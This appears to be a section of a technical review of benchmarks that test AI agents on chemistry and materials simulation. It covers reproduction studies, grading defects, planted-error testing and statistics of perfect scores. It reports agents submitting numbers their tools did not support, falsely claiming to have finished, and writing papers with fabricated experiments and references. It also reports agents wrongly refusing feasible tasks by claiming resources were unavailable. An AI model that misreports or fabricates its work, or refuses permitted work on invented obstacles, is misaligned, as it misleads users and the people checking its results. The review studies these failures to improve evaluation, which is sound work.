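Hiding the reference answers from agents helps, but they can still score points without running the tools. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks with 75 specialised tools, and kept the reference answers out of the agents' reach. With all tools switched off, the best model's score fell from 0.545 to 0.239, and the 14 models kept between about a third and a half of their scores. Some of the remaining score is legitimate, since tasks such as turning a written procedure into a structured protocol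 depend largely on reading. For energies, though, a score without tools measures recall and guessing, so a test of simulation agents should report the no-tools score for each type of task.

Another useful baseline is the score for giving the same answer every time. In Crucible, the best model only matched this baseline when predicting reaction yields.

In one Crucible run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used its tools but submitted a number that their results did not support. It planned eight calculations to find the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule, but the tool rejected four because they exceeded the time budget. The model noted that the remaining results were not enough, estimated the missing energy by scaling a correction from the other shape, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. The grader failed the answer because the number was wrong. Under the scoring rule for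 these tasks, an estimate made the same way would have earned full marks if it had been within 1 kcal/mol of the reference.

### Reproducing published results

AutoMat's 85 claims come from ten papers and cover DFT, molecular dynamics, machine learning and the movement of defects in metals. Agents could run for up to 72 hours. A judge model then compared the files each agent produced with an expert's procedure that the agent never saw.

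Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53% of the claims, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, succeeded on 23% with GPT-5.4. When the agents had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper, almost none succeeded except Claude Code with Opus. With the original code or data, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%. Even when the simulation outputs already existed and the agent only had to interpret them, the rates were 36% to 45%. The most common fault was an incomplete procedure, which the judge found in 41% to 66% of runs, depending on the agent.

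Experts also scored 40 of the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passed none of the 25 runs that the experts failed, and failed two of the 15 that they passed. Each of the 40 went to an author of the original study, so the experts knew the method well but weren't outsiders.

Haonan Huang (2026) reports a much higher success rate in *Towards grounded autonomous research*. Huang gave an agent 111 published papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, with a soft limit of two to four hours per paper. The agent, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims and within 10% for 83.2%.

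The two studies measure different things. Huang's agent decided which claims were in scope, and the score leaves out the rest. The agent could also see the published values and wrote the comparison itself. Huang argues that no invented number can go undetected in this setting, because running the calculation either reproduces the target or doesn't. That holds only if someone other than the agent confirms that the right calculation ran. In the alloy task, the agent ran a calculation and reproduced the target, but the match alone could not show that the calculation was the right one.

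A result can also differ from a paper's because the paper is wrong. Huang's agent calculated a 429 meV splitting between two electron energy levels in a single layer of tungsten disulfide, while the published value was 571 meV. A scorer would record a 25% error, but the agent's value is closer to the experimental range of 400 to 410 meV.

The agent raised 88 methodological criticisms in about 42% of the papers, although its instructions didn't ask for any. All but two came after it had run a calculation, which suggests that rerunning a study reveals problems that reading it doesn't. The count doesn't show how many of the criticisms were correct. When Huang repeated 12 of the papers on a second machine, the two runs produced some of the same types of criticism for seven of them.

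Huang then had the agent extend a 2016 paper on very small transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony. The paper had assumed that the contacts had no electrical resistance. The agent calculated how much resistance the devices could tolerate and concluded that the smallest, with a gate 5 nanometres long, would miss its performance target with realistic contacts. It did this without supervision, but only after Huang and the agent had spent about a week repairing the old simulation program.

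### Scoring settings and energies

*TritonDFT* (Hu, Talit and colleagues, 2026) introduces DFTBench, which tests whether a model can choose suitable numerical settings. For each of 68 crystals, experts ran convergence tests and took the result with the strictest settings as the reference. A model passes if its settings give an energy within a set limit of that reference. The columns show three such limits, in meV per atom.

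| Model | Within 20 | Within 10 | Within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 67.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 53.9% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.3% | 25.8% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.2 led the other models, but it used a lot of computer time to do so. At the loosest limit, its settings took 14 times as much computer time as the least demanding settings the experts had found sufficient. On magnetic materials, every model passed less than 6% of the time. These models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The reference is itself a DFT result, so a pass is evidence of precision, not of agreement with experiment.

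The same paper gives the average error in total energy as 0.0% for GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for most of the others. For the platinum cell, whose total energy is roughly −20,000 eV, an error that rounds to 0.0% could be almost 10 eV, about 90 times the energy difference between the two sites. The averages also include only runs that finished, so a model's average can improve when its hardest cases crash. A test should report errors in the quantity the user wants, in absolute units, along with the number of failed runs.

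Crucible's simulation tasks do use absolute limits. Energies must be within 1 kcal/mol of the reference and reaction barriers within 2 kcal/mol. Gemma 4 31B, which ranked only in the middle overall, scored best on energies, with 81.4%. GLM-5.3, the overall leader, managed 62.9%. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for one kind of calculation. (The 14 models didn't include GPT-6, Claude or Gemini.)

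All 14 models gave some wrong answers in runs where every calculation finished within budget. In one such run of six calculations, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning reported an incorrect reaction barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol. It had used an accurate method, but its basis set lacked diffuse functions, which describe electrons far from the nucleus and matter for negative ions.

### Whole deliverables and whole papers

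Research tasks usually produce a set of files rather than a single number. *FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 such tasks, 20 of them in quantum chemistry. A model passed a task only if its files scored at least 99.9 out of 100, which meant meeting essentially every requirement.

The highest average score was 87.9, but no system passed more than 20 of the 97 tasks, or 20.6%. The two figures are compatible. If a task has 12 equally weighted requirements and an agent meets each with a probability of 88%, independently, it scores 88 on average and completes

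0.88¹² = 22%

of the tasks. For a DFT report, the strict figure is usually the relevant one, because one wrong functional or unit can spoil the answer however good the rest is.

The agent's claim that it had finished was almost useless as a check. Of the Claude Code runs that didn't pass, 75.5% ended with such a claim. Apodex also tested its own model, which didn't rank first. The grading could still be biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged the criteria that code couldn't check and was also one of the two models with the highest pass rate.

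According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, the Carnegie Mellon University preprint "Into the Unknown" covers a review of 135 finished papers written by nine AI agents. Scientists had set the questions and criteria in advance. In 114 papers, the reviewers found integrity defects such as experiments that never took place, figures that differed from the logs, and text that contradicted the code. No paper met every criterion. The reviewers also judged 58 of 64 self-assessments by agents to be too lenient.

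The overall defect rate of 84% depends heavily on which agents were tested. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four, while the other six agents never passed. Even the ranking of the best two is uncertain, because 11 passes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true pass rate from 45% to 92%, and six passes with one from 16% to 68%.

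*ScientistOne* (2026), which describes another research agent, reports similar defects. Its audit of 75 AI-written papers found made-up references, method sections that described work nobody had done, and scores on the wrong scale. Every competing system had faults of this kind.

### Scoring a refusal

Seven of Crucible's design tasks ask for a molecule that can't exist, so the correct response is an empty answer. The 14 models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that one of the constraints could not be met.

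Agents also refuse tasks they could complete. In one AutoMat run, the agent needed pseudopotential files for bromine, caesium and lead. The bromine file was version 1.4, so the agent searched for version 1.4 of the other two, which exist only as version 1. It then reported that the files were unavailable and stopped. Early versions of Huang's agent often wrongly claimed that Quantum ESPRESSO couldn't do a task. Adding two short text files about the program, and a rule to consult them before refusing, ended these refusals in a trial on 15 papers.

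AutoMat contains only claims that experts consider reproducible, so an agent can't earn credit there for a justified refusal. A test needs both feasible and infeasible tasks, and it needs to measure separately how often the agent answers when there was no result and how often it refuses when it could have obtained one.

### Errors in the answer key

A low score can also come from a faulty test. The best models had been stuck at around 60% on SciCode, a widely used benchmark of scientific programming. *SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the benchmark's 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the test to reject correct solutions.

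In the largest group, with 77 defects, the reference answer depended on a convention that the question didn't state, such as a unit, sign or starting index. Another 33 defects were wrong reference answers, including one with a sign error in a formula for rotations. Some tolerances were impossible to meet. One test required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic allows.

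The platinum question could fail in the same ways. If the answer key contains "0.1078" and the question doesn't ask for electronvolts, a correct answer of 10.40 kJ/mol counts as wrong. If whoever wrote the key misread rydbergs as hartrees, the key contains 0.2156 eV, and only agents that make the same mistake pass. If the question doesn't name the functional, it has several correct answers.

After the corrections, the scores of 12 models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. Whole-problem scores rose more because one failed step fails the whole problem, so defects that affected 54% of the steps affected 91% of the problems. The model that had led on whole problems dropped to sixth.

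Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the corrected questions, although Hu, Deng and colleagues argue that they added only what was needed to make the problems solvable. They also carried out all the reviews themselves. Still, their results suggest that when every system fails the same requirement, somebody should check the requirement before concluding that the systems are at fault. In FrontierChallenge, the highest average score on the electrochemistry tasks was 94.9, yet no system passed any of them, which could mean either that the missing step is hard or that the grader is wrong.

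### Planting known errors

Most of these benchmarks measure the agent. To measure the checks, the tester has to know which runs are wrong, and the surest way is to plant the errors:

1. **Start from verified runs.** An expert confirms a set of complete runs. Untouched copies serve as controls, and they should include correct results that look odd, such as PBE favouring the hollow site.
2. **Plant one error at a time.** Otherwise nobody can tell which error the check detected. Luo and colleagues followed this principle when they isolated each kind of flaw in a separate experiment.
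3. **Plant each error in several cases.** Huang found bugs in the transistor program that partly cancelled each other for the published devices and showed up only with other shapes and grids.
4. **Hide the labels.** The agent, the judge model and any human reviewer should not know which runs are altered.
5. **Repeat every case.** A check that involves a language model may catch an error once and miss it the next time.
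6. **Report two rates for each link.** The false-approval rate is the share of altered runs that pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the check rejects.

For the platinum case, the planted errors could include:

| Link | Planted error | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | LDA pseudopotentials in a run that the user wanted with PBE | Reject the input |
| Convergence | A limit of five rounds on the on-top run | Return no energy |
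| Units | A script that reads rydbergs as hartrees | Reject 0.2156 eV |
| Missing result | Asterisks in place of the hollow energy | Report "not determined" |
| Report | "LDA" in a sentence that cites the PBE record | Reject the sentence |
| None | An untouched run | Approve |

A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the two rates. If 90 of 100 runs are sound, a check that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

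Planted errors show how many mistakes the checks miss, but not how many the agent makes in ordinary use. A test built from difficult cases can't show that either. SciIntegrity-Bench, for example, found problems in 34.2% of 231 runs, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), but Yang and colleagues had designed its tasks as dilemmas. The natural error rate has to come from an expert's review of ordinary runs. If a run contains at most one error, the share of all runs that are wrong and still pass is

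e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + …

where e is how often the agent makes an error at a given link, and m is how often the checks miss it. Suppose the agent makes set-up errors in 10% of runs and the checks miss 5% of them, while it makes unit errors in only 2% of runs but the checks miss half. Set-up errors then spoil 0.5% of all runs, and unit errors spoil 1%. The rarer error does more harm, so the group should improve the unit check first.

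### How much a perfect score proves

LatticeMind passed all 132 of its benchmark runs, but its true failure rate need not be zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

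For 132 runs, the approximation gives 2.3% and the exact formula 2.2%.

The 132 runs were not independent, however. They were 44 requests, each repeated with three models. If a request is easy for one model, it is probably easy for the others, and all three runs used the same tools and checks. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between runs of the same request, and estimate the effective number of runs as

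n_eff = 132 / (1 + 2ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective runs | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 44 | 6.6% |

Without any failures, the data can't show which row applies, so the cautious choice is 6.6%. (The 92% success rate given earlier for a single model corresponds to an 8% failure rate, which is higher than 6.6% because it comes from a stricter, two-sided interval.) AutoMat has a similar problem, because its 85 claims come from only ten papers.

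The same formula applies to checks. AutoMat's judge approved none of the 25 runs that experts had failed, but its true false-approval rate could still be as high as 11%. If a tester plants ten errors at each of six links and the checks catch all 60, the overall false-approval rate is probably below 5%, but the rate at any one link could be as high as 26%. A tester needs 59 independent cases without a miss to show that a rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

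Repeating the same cases shows how consistent a system is, but it doesn't replace testing new ones. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time. One always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every request. Rerunning a calculation can expose the second system's errors but never the first's.

A stable average doesn't show which kind of system it is. Liu and colleagues ran every Crucible task three times per model, and the overall scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.015. That sounds consistent, but if every one of the 1,078 tasks were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be

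0.5 / √1078 = 0.015

The report should therefore give, for each request, how many of the repeated runs were right.

All these limits apply only to requests like those in the test. Even a failure rate below 6.6% on LatticeMind's tutorial-based requests gives little assurance about a magnetic oxide that no tutorial covers.
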